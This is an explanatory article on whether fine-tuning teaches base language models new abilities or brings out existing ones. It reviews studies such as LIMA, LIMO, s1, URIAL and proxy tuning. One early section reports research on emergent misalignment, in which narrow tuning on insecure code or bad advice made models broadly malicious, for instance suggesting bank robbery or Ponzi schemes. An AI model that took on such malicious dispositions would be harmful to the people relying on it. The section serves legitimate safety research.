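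Suppose the odds that the model is writing as a malicious programmer rather than as the assistant start at 1 to 1,000, and that the programmer is ten times as likely as the assistant to write a given piece of insecure code. After three such examples the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the programmer. The numbers are invented, and real training moves more slowly, but they show how a little evidence can produce a large change when the model can already write as either character.

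This view is about the model's character, and it is compatible with tuning adding new abilities, such as the tool syntax. Marks and colleagues also doubt its strictest form, that a tuned model is still a pure predictor with revised probabilities. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability question and a request to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued with the result that led to the harmless question 88 percent of the time, and with the other result 1 percent of the time. Across several versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

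A pure predictor would give each side of a fair coin equal probability, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have carried over into other text the model generates, which would be consistent with a looser form of the view. They are also unsure whether the view will hold as developers scale up post-training.

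### Six thousand examples of insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that tuning on bad advice also caused it. When they asked a model tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

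Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it broadly malicious, and the amount of data can't explain this. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear with secure code, or with insecure code presented as educational. Marks and colleagues describe a similar remedy, in which the model no longer becomes broadly malicious if the prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. Training on essentially the same insecure code can therefore change the model's general behaviour or leave it unchanged, depending on the prompt.

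Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. One feature became more active after the bad training, and in pre-training text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the tuned models made such answers less common. Further tuning on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers.

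These results fit the view that tuning selected a character the model had already learned. But Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pre-training data, which made it better suited to finding old features than new ones. Marks and colleagues raise the related concern that features reused from pre-training may be easier to interpret, so researchers may notice them more often.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose as a further explanation that the training also damages the model's ability to portray distinct characters. They had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the ends of the 0-to-5 scale 19 percent of the time before tuning and 73 percent after tuning on insecure code. Tuning on secure code also raised the figure, to 48 percent, so some of the change came from tuning on code of any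 kind.

Across four model families, tuning on insecure code lowered alignment scores by about 25 to 51 points out of 100, with no statistically detectable loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The comparison used only 228 MMLU questions, so it could have missed a small loss.

The example shows that a small tuning set need not have a small effect, but it doesn't settle whether the model acquired anything. GPT-4o could presumably already write flawed code or describe a bank robbery on request, and the misalignment scores measure what a model tends to write rather than what it is able to write. Tuning most likely changed the model's default behaviour, which counts as acquiring something only if the term covers dispositions as well as abilities. GPT-4o had also already been through post-training, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how a base model becomes an assistant.

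### Observations that would count against each view

A fair test of whether tuning adds an ability or brings out one the model already has requires a serious attempt to elicit the ability from the base model, with varied prompts and many samples. It also requires some knowledge of the pre-training and mid-training data, because an ability that looks new may have come from there. Under these conditions, the two views lead to different predictions.

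| View | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning selects a format (Zhou and colleagues) | A small, varied set of good examples brings a model close to its best scores. | Scores on hard tests keep rising with more examples after the format of the answers has settled. |
| Tuning extracts valuable behaviour (Lambert) | The base model sometimes solves the problems that the tuned model solves reliably. | The tuned model reliably solves problems that the base model fails in every one of many attempts, beyond what chance would explain. |
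| Tuning selects a character (Marks and colleagues) | Narrow training spreads to other behaviour typical of the same kind of person, unless the prompt supplies an innocent reason for it. | Narrow training regularly produces traits that fit no character in the earlier data, or goals that persist whichever character the model portrays. |
| Post-training teaches skills | Gains depend on correct and relevant examples, and extend to material missing from the earlier data. | Wrong answers, unrelated examples or a prompt alone produce the same gains. |

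## Experiments that vary the amount and content of the tuning data

Zhou and colleagues tested their hypothesis by tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, and called the result LIMA. Of the examples, 400 were highly rated questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 were pieces of fiction from a Reddit writing forum. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves, in the even tone of a helpful assistant, and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

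Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than that of GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, in 43 percent of cases. The figure was 58 percent against Google's Bard and 65 percent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences. Raters also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, which started from the same base model but was tuned on 52,000 examples.

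### Quantity, quality and diversity in LIMA

To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had GPT-3.5 grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Tuning on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality led to grades half a point higher than tuning on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The filtered examples also led to much higher grades than 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are just as well written but all answer "how to" questions. The researchers interpreted this as a benefit of diversity, though they noted that the two sites differ in other ways. When they enlarged the Stack Exchange set up to sixteenfold while keeping its quality constant, the grades stayed flat.

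A few examples of the right kind could make a large difference. LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and when the researchers tested it in ten live conversations, 45 percent of its replies were excellent and 15 of 42 failed. After they added 30 sample dialogues and tuned the base model again, 76 percent of the replies were excellent and one of 46 failed. In another test, as few as six examples determined whether the model could write text with a complicated structure.

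As tuning went on, GPT-3.5 rated LIMA's answers more highly, but LIMA's loss rose on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that the researchers had held back, meaning it became worse at predicting them. If LIMA had mainly been learning the content of good answers, it should have become better at predicting them. The result makes more sense if tuning was narrowing the model's output to one style of answer and making it worse at predicting the many other styles on the site.

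These results all fit the view that tuning selects a format, but each measurement depends on a person or a model judging which answer looks better.

### What preference judgments miss

Raghavendra and colleagues tested how far such judgments can depart from accuracy. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The first copy solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the second 46.5 percent. They then had GPT-4o compare the two copies' answers, using the prompt from Zhou and colleagues' comparison. It picked the LIMA copy's answer in 84.4 percent of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24 percent.

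GPT-4o was a better judge on questions that take two steps of factual reasoning. The specialised copy was more accurate on these, at 36 percent against 21, and GPT-4o preferred it by 57 percent to 20. The mathematics copy wrote terse working in a fixed layout, which probably counted against it. But GPT-4o still preferred a model with a third of the accuracy, so its preferences can't establish that 1,000 general examples bring out everything a base model can do.

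Human raters have a similar weakness. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues studied open models tuned to imitate the answers of stronger commercial ones. Imitation improved the models' style, persona and adherence to instructions, but they still fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving, and crowd workers had trouble noticing these shortfalls. The researchers concluded that a competitor with an equally good base model could cheaply copy an assistant's manner, so a lasting advantage would have to come from the base model.

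### Scores that keep rising with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues therefore scored models on tests with right answers. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples for mathematics, two-step questions, coding and instruction following. For each model and task, they fitted the accuracy $P$, in percent, to a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

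Here $a$ is roughly the score after a single example, and a larger $b$ means a flatter curve. The GSM8K scores below are calculated from the published values of $a$ and $b$.

| Base model | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 48% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 33% | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 15% | 22% |

More examples raise every model's score, and 1,000 are not enough to reach the best score. The base model matters more, since Llama 3 scores higher with 100 examples than Llama 2 does with 7,500.

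The power law can't hold indefinitely, because for Llama 3 8B it predicts a perfect score at about 280,000 examples and scores above the maximum after that. It is also nearly flat for some tasks. Ten times as many examples raised Llama 3 8B's coding score by only about a tenth of its value, and the same was true of its instruction-following score with Dolly, a general set of questions and answers. On that kind of data, the power law is hard to distinguish from the plateau that Zhou and colleagues saw, so the two findings disagree mostly about mathematics and multi-step reasoning.

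Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake, to separate style from reasoning. Formatting mistakes fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full training set. This counts against the view that tuning teaches only format.

Their statistical support for this claim is weaker. Across training-set sizes, the total number of mathematics mistakes correlated with reasoning mistakes (r² = 0.98), but almost as strongly with formatting mistakes (r² = 0.93). They compared only four sizes, counting the untuned model, and almost any two quantities that both fall will correlate over four points. The test prompts also included no solved examples to show what kind of answer was expected, which partly accounts for the untuned model's scores. The missing examples can't explain the rise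 in scores after the first 100 training examples, because the answer format had largely settled by then.

The largest mathematics sets extend the range by a factor of nearly two thousand. Scores were still improving when OpenMathInstruct 2 reached about 14 million examples, but a set this large need not cover millions of different problems. Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) made the 1.8 million examples in its predecessor, *OpenMathInstruct-1*, by having Mixtral, an open model, write solutions to problems from just two tests, GSM8K and MATH, which uses competition problems. GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, so most of the examples must be further solutions to problems already in the set. A 70-billion-parameter model tuned on part of the data scored 84.6 percent on GSM8K and 50.7 percent on MATH.

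A hundredth solution to the same problem might show the model a method it lacked, or give it more practice at a method it already used unreliably. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of scaling with synthetic data enlarged the source along with the dataset. When both grow together, a curve that rises to millions of examples mixes the effect of new problems with the effect of repetition. The paper's own experiments keep the source fixed and only generate more data from it.

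### Competition mathematics from about 1,000 examples

Two experiments in early 2025 seemed to contradict the lesson about mathematics. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tuned a model on 817 problems with long worked solutions, chosen from tens of millions of candidates. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 questions with reasoning traces written by Google's Gemini. Both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and tested the tuned models on AIME24, the 30 problems from a 2024 American competition for strong high-school students, and on 500 problems from MATH.

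| Further tuning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME24 | MATH500 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 79.4% | Ye and colleagues |
| LIMO, 817 examples | 57.1% | 94.8% | Ye and colleagues |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples | 50.2% | 80.6% | Ye and colleagues |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5% | 59.2% | Ye and colleagues |
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| s1, 1,000 chosen examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
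| 1,000 random examples from the same pool | 36.7% | 90.6% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| The whole pool, 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | Muennighoff and colleagues |

The untuned scores differ because Ye and colleagues averaged 16 answers to each AIME problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues took one. With only 30 problems, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that training on the 59,000 examples could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better than training on the chosen 1,000, so their experiment doesn't show that the extra 58,000 were useless. DeepSeek's comparable model, trained on about 800,000 reasoning examples, scored 72.6 percent on AIME24. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could be enough to match that score.

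The content of the examples mattered. Tuning on NuminaMath's 100,000 shorter solutions made the model worse than it was before tuning. Ye and colleagues also sorted solutions to 500 problems into five grades by how well they explained and checked each step. Tuning on the best grade gave an AIME24 score about 15 points higher than tuning on the worst. Using harder problems instead of easy ones raised the score by 16 points.

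Correct answers mattered less. The researchers graded only 53.6 percent of the solutions in the s1 set as correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. The score nearly doubled even though about half the training answers were wrong, so the examples are unlikely to work mainly by teaching mathematical results. The model could still have learned methods from the wrong solutions, since a failed attempt at a hard problem can contain many sound steps.

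Both groups explained their results by an ability the model already had before tuning. Ye and colleagues proposed that a model with enough mathematical knowledge from pre-training needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it in extended reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues offered a similar explanation as a hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states as a finding that the 1,000 examples reveal a reasoning capability "latent in pretrained weights".

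The experiments show that a small tuning set is enough to change a heavily trained model from short answers to long reasoning. They don't show how much of the model's earlier ability came from pre-training. Alibaba had already tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before these experiments, and some of the ability may have come from that stage.

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of the starting model by tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and architecture, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0 percent on AIME24 and 60.4 percent on MATH500. They attribute the newer model's 47-point lead on AIME24 to better pre-training data, particularly in mathematics and code. The two models also differ in their post-training, so the test supports the claim that prior training was essential but doesn't show which part of it was.

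The better starting model may also explain why these results conflict with the imitation experiments of 2023. LIMO and s1 used imitation too, since stronger models wrote many of LIMO's solutions and all of s1's traces, yet their models became much better at solving problems. The 2025 researchers could also copy long reasoning, which the assistants of 2023 rarely showed. A model can learn what a good answer looks like by imitating short final answers, but imitating thousands of words of working also teaches it to spend more computation on a problem. These experiments did not test the two changes separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

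### Facts the base model did not know

Factual knowledge gives a sharper test, because researchers can check whether the model could already answer a question. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned the new facts more slowly than those it already knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises the result as showing that a larger share of new facts made the model more prone to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as if they were true. According to *Gradual Learning* (2024), the study also found that tuning on facts the model could probably answer already gave better test accuracy and preserved more of its earlier knowledge.

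One plausible reason is that a model can lower its loss during tuning by learning to guess. Suppose a tuning example asks for the capital of a country the model learned nothing about in pre-training, and gives a confident one-word answer. The model can lower its loss by memorising that name, which helps with only one question. It can also become more likely to produce a name whenever it hasn't learned the answer, which lowers the loss a little on every such example. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes later studies that fit this account. In one, models answered unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in their tuning data were answered. In another, newly learned names became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

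So tuning can add facts, but it does so inefficiently and can teach a bad habit at the same time. This supports the practical side of the superficial alignment hypothesis, that developers should leave most facts to pre-training, but contradicts any claim that tuning cannot add them.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a model can reason with a new fact. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. To compare the base model with a copy already tuned to answer two-step questions about older facts, they tuned both on the direct questions, with the event and the answer as the response.

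| Model and question type | Before the events | After tuning on the events | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, direct | 8% | 65% | 49% |
| Base model, two-step | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Reasoning-tuned copy, direct | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| Reasoning-tuned copy, two-step | 27% | 55% | 71% |

They concluded that tuning for reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge and use it. The final scores support this conclusion, but the gains give it less support. Tuning on the events raised the base model's score by 57 points on direct questions and 25 on two-step questions, and the copy's by 49 and 28. The copy's higher final scores came mainly from its higher starting scores. It answered 32 direct questions correctly before it had seen any of the events, although its tuning data contained nothing from after the cutoff. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, and others may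 be answers that the base model could have given but didn't.

The last column is stronger evidence for the same point. Even with the event in its prompt, the base model missed half of the direct questions, so much of its failure did not come from missing knowledge. The copy scored 37 points higher than the base model on both kinds of question in this condition. Practice at answering therefore helped most when the fact was already available, much as Jang and colleagues found with their invented capitals. The results for the events themselves still clearly show that the copy acquired some new knowledge, though only a small amount.

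### Varying the pre-training instead

The experiments so far either change the tuning data and keep the base model fixed, or compare base models that differ in many ways at once. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro and Char*, took checkpoints of one small model, OLMo-1B, from a series of points during its pre-training. They tuned each checkpoint in the same way, with 6,000 examples per task, and tested it before and after tuning with four solved examples in the prompt.

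The tasks fell into two groups. In the first, which included a common-sense test called HellaSwag, the base model's score rose during pre-training and tuning added nothing, even at early checkpoints when the model was still poor at the task. The second group included MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. On these tasks, the base model's score stayed the same throughout pre-training, but tuning raised it greatly at every checkpoint, and by more at later checkpoints.

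Pre-training was therefore improving something relevant to MNLI even while the base model's score stayed flat, including when the prompt contained examples. But the result doesn't show that the model could already do the task. Better general representations of sentences would produce the same curves, because they would make any new task easier to learn from 6,000 examples. Sun and Dredze had only one model with usable checkpoints, and at one billion parameters it may lack abilities that larger models have.

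In the same experiments, tuning on classification tasks lowered checkpoints' scores on writing summaries or questions by an average of 61 percent. Checkpoints tuned on writing tasks kept their classification scores, but those scores were already at chance level before tuning. Tuning can therefore improve performance on one task while greatly reducing it on another, and a curve for a single task won't show this.

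Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, changed the pre-training data. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One model's data contained only general text, mathematics and code, while a fifth of the others' data was questions with worked answers. They then instruction-tuned each model on 4.8 million reasoning examples. After this tuning, the best of the models with early reasoning data averaged 51.0 on tests of mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. The model without such data averaged 34.0 even with twice as much tuning. After reinforcement learning, the best model scored 18.7 points higher than the one without early reasoning data.

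This is strong evidence that doubling the tuning set wasn't enough, but Akter and colleagues go further and describe it as proof that tuning can't make up for weak pre-training. A fifth of a trillion tokens is 200 billion, far more than most tuning sets hold, so the two models had very different amounts of reasoning data in total. The comparison with their weakest model that had early reasoning data is also closer than it looks from the averages. That model averaged 37.3, and its early reasoning data came from a small, carefully chosen set. The model with doubled tuning scored slightly higher in science, 40.7 against 40.0, and 2.5 points lower in mathematics. Three quarters of the gap in the average came from coding.

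Like Ye and colleagues, they found that results in the tuning stage were sensitive to the content of the data. Doubling a large set of mixed quality left the average score unchanged and lowered the mathematics score from 28.4 to 23.5. Keeping only examples with answers longer than 4,096 tokens raised the average from 32.8 to 42.7 for the same base model. Longer answers often contain more careful reasoning, but they also teach the model to write at length. Part of what researchers call data quality may therefore be format, which would make the ten-point gain more consistent with Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis than it first appears.

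The extreme case is to pre-train only on instructions and answers, with no ordinary text. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) did this in *FineInstructions* with 1.8-billion-parameter models. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates, matched the templates to web documents, and had small language models fill them in. At least 80 percent of each answer had to be text copied from the document, so the knowledge came largely from the same pages. Each document yielded about three instruction-answer pairs, and the researchers kept the total number of tokens the same as in the original text.

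On MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning questions, the model trained on 23 billion tokens of such pairs scored 31.7 percent, against 17.8 percent for one trained on the original documents. With 300 billion tokens, the scores were 33.0 and 24.0 percent. Patel and colleagues concede that standard pre-training would probably make a model better at predicting ordinary text. Their main comparison also omits the most obvious baseline, a model trained on the documents and then tuned on a normal instruction set. A small amount of such tuning might have produced some of the same gain.

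Even so, the experiment weakens the inference from size. Instruction data makes up a small fraction of training partly because people have written so little of it, which Patel and colleagues give as the reason for the usual recipe. Once software can turn any document into questions and answers, developers can make the fraction as large as they like. The fraction then reflects their choice about where to put the data and is weak evidence of how much a model could learn from it.

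### Reading a curve of scores against examples

The curve of average test score against number of tuning examples can be identical for a model that becomes more reliable at problems it could already solve and a model that learns to solve new ones. Suppose two base models each score 20 percent on a test. The first solves every problem one time in five, while the second always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. If tuning raises both scores to 60 percent, the first model has become more reliable and the second has learned to solve new problems.

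Most of the curves above are averages of this kind, so a steady rise doesn't by itself favour acquisition. An early plateau isn't enough to favour elicitation either, because it can mean that the model has reached the limit of what it knew, that the new examples repeat the old ones, as in LIMA's Stack Exchange set, or that the grader can't detect further improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues add that the dispute over saturation can't be settled until the parties agree on a target score.

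*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) estimates the contribution of pre-training from the curve of loss against tuning data. Its formula includes a "pre-learned data size", meant to capture the relevant knowledge that the model gained before tuning. A model with a large value behaves as if it had already worked through many examples of the task, so its loss starts lower and the first few new examples change little. The idea is sensible, but because the value comes from fitting the curve, it would be large both for a model that already had the ability and for one whose good general preparation let it learn the task quickly.

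Comparisons between base models are more informative. When one model reaches 62 percent and another 22 percent after tuning on the same 7,500 examples, the difference must have arisen before tuning. Such comparisons show that pre-training matters a great deal, which few people in this debate deny, but they don't show whether the better model already had the ability or was only better prepared to learn it.

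The news events avoid this problem because each has a date. If a model's pre-training data ended in March 2023, it can't have included the year's most streamed song. If the model reliably names the artist after tuning, the tuning almost certainly supplied the fact. A method for solving equations has no such date, and some version of it probably appears many times in several trillion tokens of text. To test a skill in a comparable way, researchers could invent a method that nobody had written down before.

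## Experiments that get assistant behaviour without instruction tuning

If a base model can act like an assistant without any change to its weights, it didn't need tuning to acquire the ability. Several groups have tested this by changing only the prompt, or only how the software picks each token. Others trained the model on data that doesn't teach it how to respond to requests, as tuning data usually does.

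A prompt or a second model that helps choose the tokens, when used in place of tuning, can supply information that the base model lacks. The less the prompt or second model could have contributed, the stronger the evidence that the base model already had the ability.

### Comparing two models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how often a base model and its tuned version would pick different tokens. They had the tuned model answer a question, taking its most probable token every time. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called the position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

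In a comparison of Llama 2 7B with its chat version across 1,000 questions, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 percent marginal and 7.8 percent shifted. Two other pairs of models, in which the tuned model had been through instruction tuning only, gave similar results. The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or layout of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or that belong to a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In one example, the answer "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length appeared at unshifted positions. The base and tuned models differed most at the start of an answer.

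Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from the base model. The kinds of token that shifted support this, but the percentages are less informative than they look. In a 100-token answer, 77.7 percent agreement leaves about 22 positions where the base model would have written something else, and any of those differences could change the rest of the answer. The method doesn't measure that effect because the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's preceding text, not its own. Some of the agreement also comes from easy predictions, such as the rest of a half-written word, which any competent model can make.

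As Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could still be very hard. Training that adds knowledge can also shift few tokens. In *ADEPT* (2025), further pre-training shifted only 2.18 percent of tokens and, according to the paper, effectively added medical knowledge.

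Later measurements on reasoning data are similar. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), instruction tuning left 78.9 percent of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5 percent. Both that paper and *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning changes the base model's choices less than instruction tuning does.

### Three examples in the prompt

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style should produce much of the same behaviour. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens that precedes every question. It contains a general description of a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three example questions with answers that the researchers wrote in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. In one example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend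 who stole some money, and the answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT graded safety. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a simple question template, 3.18 with ordinary examples in the prompt and 4.33 with URIAL. Its official chat version scored 4.47. With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than official tuning, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and by 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama 2 70B. With only a single example, Llama 2 70B scored 4.62.

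Three examples can't contain the answers to 1,000 varied questions, so most of the content must have come from the base model. The prompt supplied the style, which is also information (researchers have since measured the length of such prompts in bits). The style may also have raised the grades GPT-4 gave the answers. Lin and colleagues found that the open models, including those prompted with URIAL, were still weak at coding and mathematics, and thought tuning might remain necessary for such tasks.

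### Where the prompt falls short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more models and on MT-Bench, an established test in which GPT-4 grades answers to a question and a follow-up out of 10. OpenAI gave them access to the base version of GPT-4, which it doesn't offer to the public.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned version | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned version |
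|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Zhao and colleagues compared URIAL on nine models. It won on first answers only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which were in the original study. It lost for the other seven, and by a wide margin for some of the strongest.

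Part of the gap on follow-up questions arises because the prompt's examples don't include any. Adding three examples with follow-up questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. Adding more single-question examples improved first answers, but the scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

The official tuned models had also been trained on far more than three examples, often with preference training as well. Zhao and colleagues therefore made a fairer comparison by using the same examples either in the prompt or to tune the model. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods gave first answers of almost equal quality with up to 50 examples, after which only tuning kept improving. For Llama 3.1 8B, tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to match prompting with 20 or 30.

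Tuning on more examples improved the model's answers to follow-up questions, even though none of the examples included a follow-up, whereas adding more examples to the prompt made those answers worse. The researchers suggest that a prompt lets the model infer a style but gives too weak a signal for the model to benefit from many examples. If so, prompting is a limited way to bring out an ability, and a low score with URIAL is poor evidence that the base model lacks that ability.

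Some of URIAL's success came from how the software chose tokens, not from the examples in the prompt. Lin and colleagues had set it to always take the most probable token and to penalise repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. So random sampling is partly responsible for a base model's usual rambling, and other changes to the sampling method can recover some reasoning.

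### Training that leaves out the instructions

Zhao and colleagues also tested the questions and answers in the examples separately. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.94 when given answers without their questions, almost as high as the 6.99 it scored with complete examples. With questions but no answers it scored 5.90, lower than the 6.52 it scored in this test with no examples.

Hewitt and colleagues found something similar in training. They tuned two base models on LIMA's responses with the instructions left blank, so the training data contained good answers without the questions. In other runs, they tuned the models on both instructions and responses, but only from a single narrow task. A language model then compared the resulting models' answers with those of a model tuned on LIMA's instructions and responses together. A win rate of 50 percent would mean equal quality.

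| Change to the base model | Win rate, Llama 2 7B | Win rate, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Tuning on 1,030 LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Tuning on 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Tuning on 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Tuning on 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Tuning on 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Tuning on 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
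| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

A model can't learn to match answers to questions from data without questions, so it must have learned to do so in pre-training, even though these experiments (apart from the rules) change its weights. Some answers begin by restating the question, which could have taught the model the matching, but removing such openings left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged, at 43.3 percent.

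A further test suggests why the base models fail on their own. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gives a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a good response to some other instruction. The base version of Llama 2 did so 80.4 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4 percent. The base model could already match most responses to their instructions, but it gave higher probability to text that wasn't an answer.

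The narrow tasks show that the training responses need not resemble the desired ones. A model tuned only on mathematics problems gave a sensible prose answer when asked how the US states got their names. The main sign of its training was that it tended to end answers with four hash symbols and a number, as the mathematics solutions do. The chess-tuned models were the exception and replied to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all games open with one of a few moves, which makes the first tokens very predictable. They advise developers to test a model tuned for one task as thoroughly as a general chatbot, because it may follow other instructions too.

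Instead of training, the three rules use a short program to adjust the base model's probabilities at each step. One rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, another makes words already used less likely, and the third makes 15 particular tokens more or less likely by fixed amounts. For example, it makes "I" and "We" less likely because the base model often began mistaken refusals with them. Removing any one rule reduced the win rate to between 10.4 and 16.3 percent.

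No rule contains a fact or refers to the user's question, so almost everything in the answers came from the base model. The answers were often poor. When asked about the names of the states, the model with the rules described the size and history of the country instead. It won 24.4 percent of comparisons against a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about 1,000 examples, so it was well short of a good assistant.

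### Adding a small model's tuning to a large base model

A more powerful replacement for tuning is a second, smaller model. Suppose a developer has a large base model and two versions of a small one, before and after tuning. The difference between the two small versions shows how tuning changed each token's probability, and the software can apply the same change to the large model as it writes:

$$p(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{large base}}(x) \times \frac{p_{\text{small tuned}}(x)}{p_{\text{small base}}(x)}$$

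The symbol $\propto$ means the software rescales the results to add up to 1. Two groups published this method within months of each other. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) calls it emulated fine-tuning, and *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls it proxy tuning.

One example question from Mitchell and colleagues is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The following probabilities are invented and cover only three possible tokens.

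| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Tuned ÷ base | Large base × ratio | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.048 | 6% |
| Paris | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 1.92 | 0.691 | 85% |
| Beijing | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 1.92 | 0.077 | 9% |

The large base model is likely to continue with the year, which is true but doesn't answer the question. The small tuned model has learned to give a place but doesn't favour the right one. The combination answers "Paris" because the small models' ratio removes the year and the large model makes Paris nine times as likely as Beijing.

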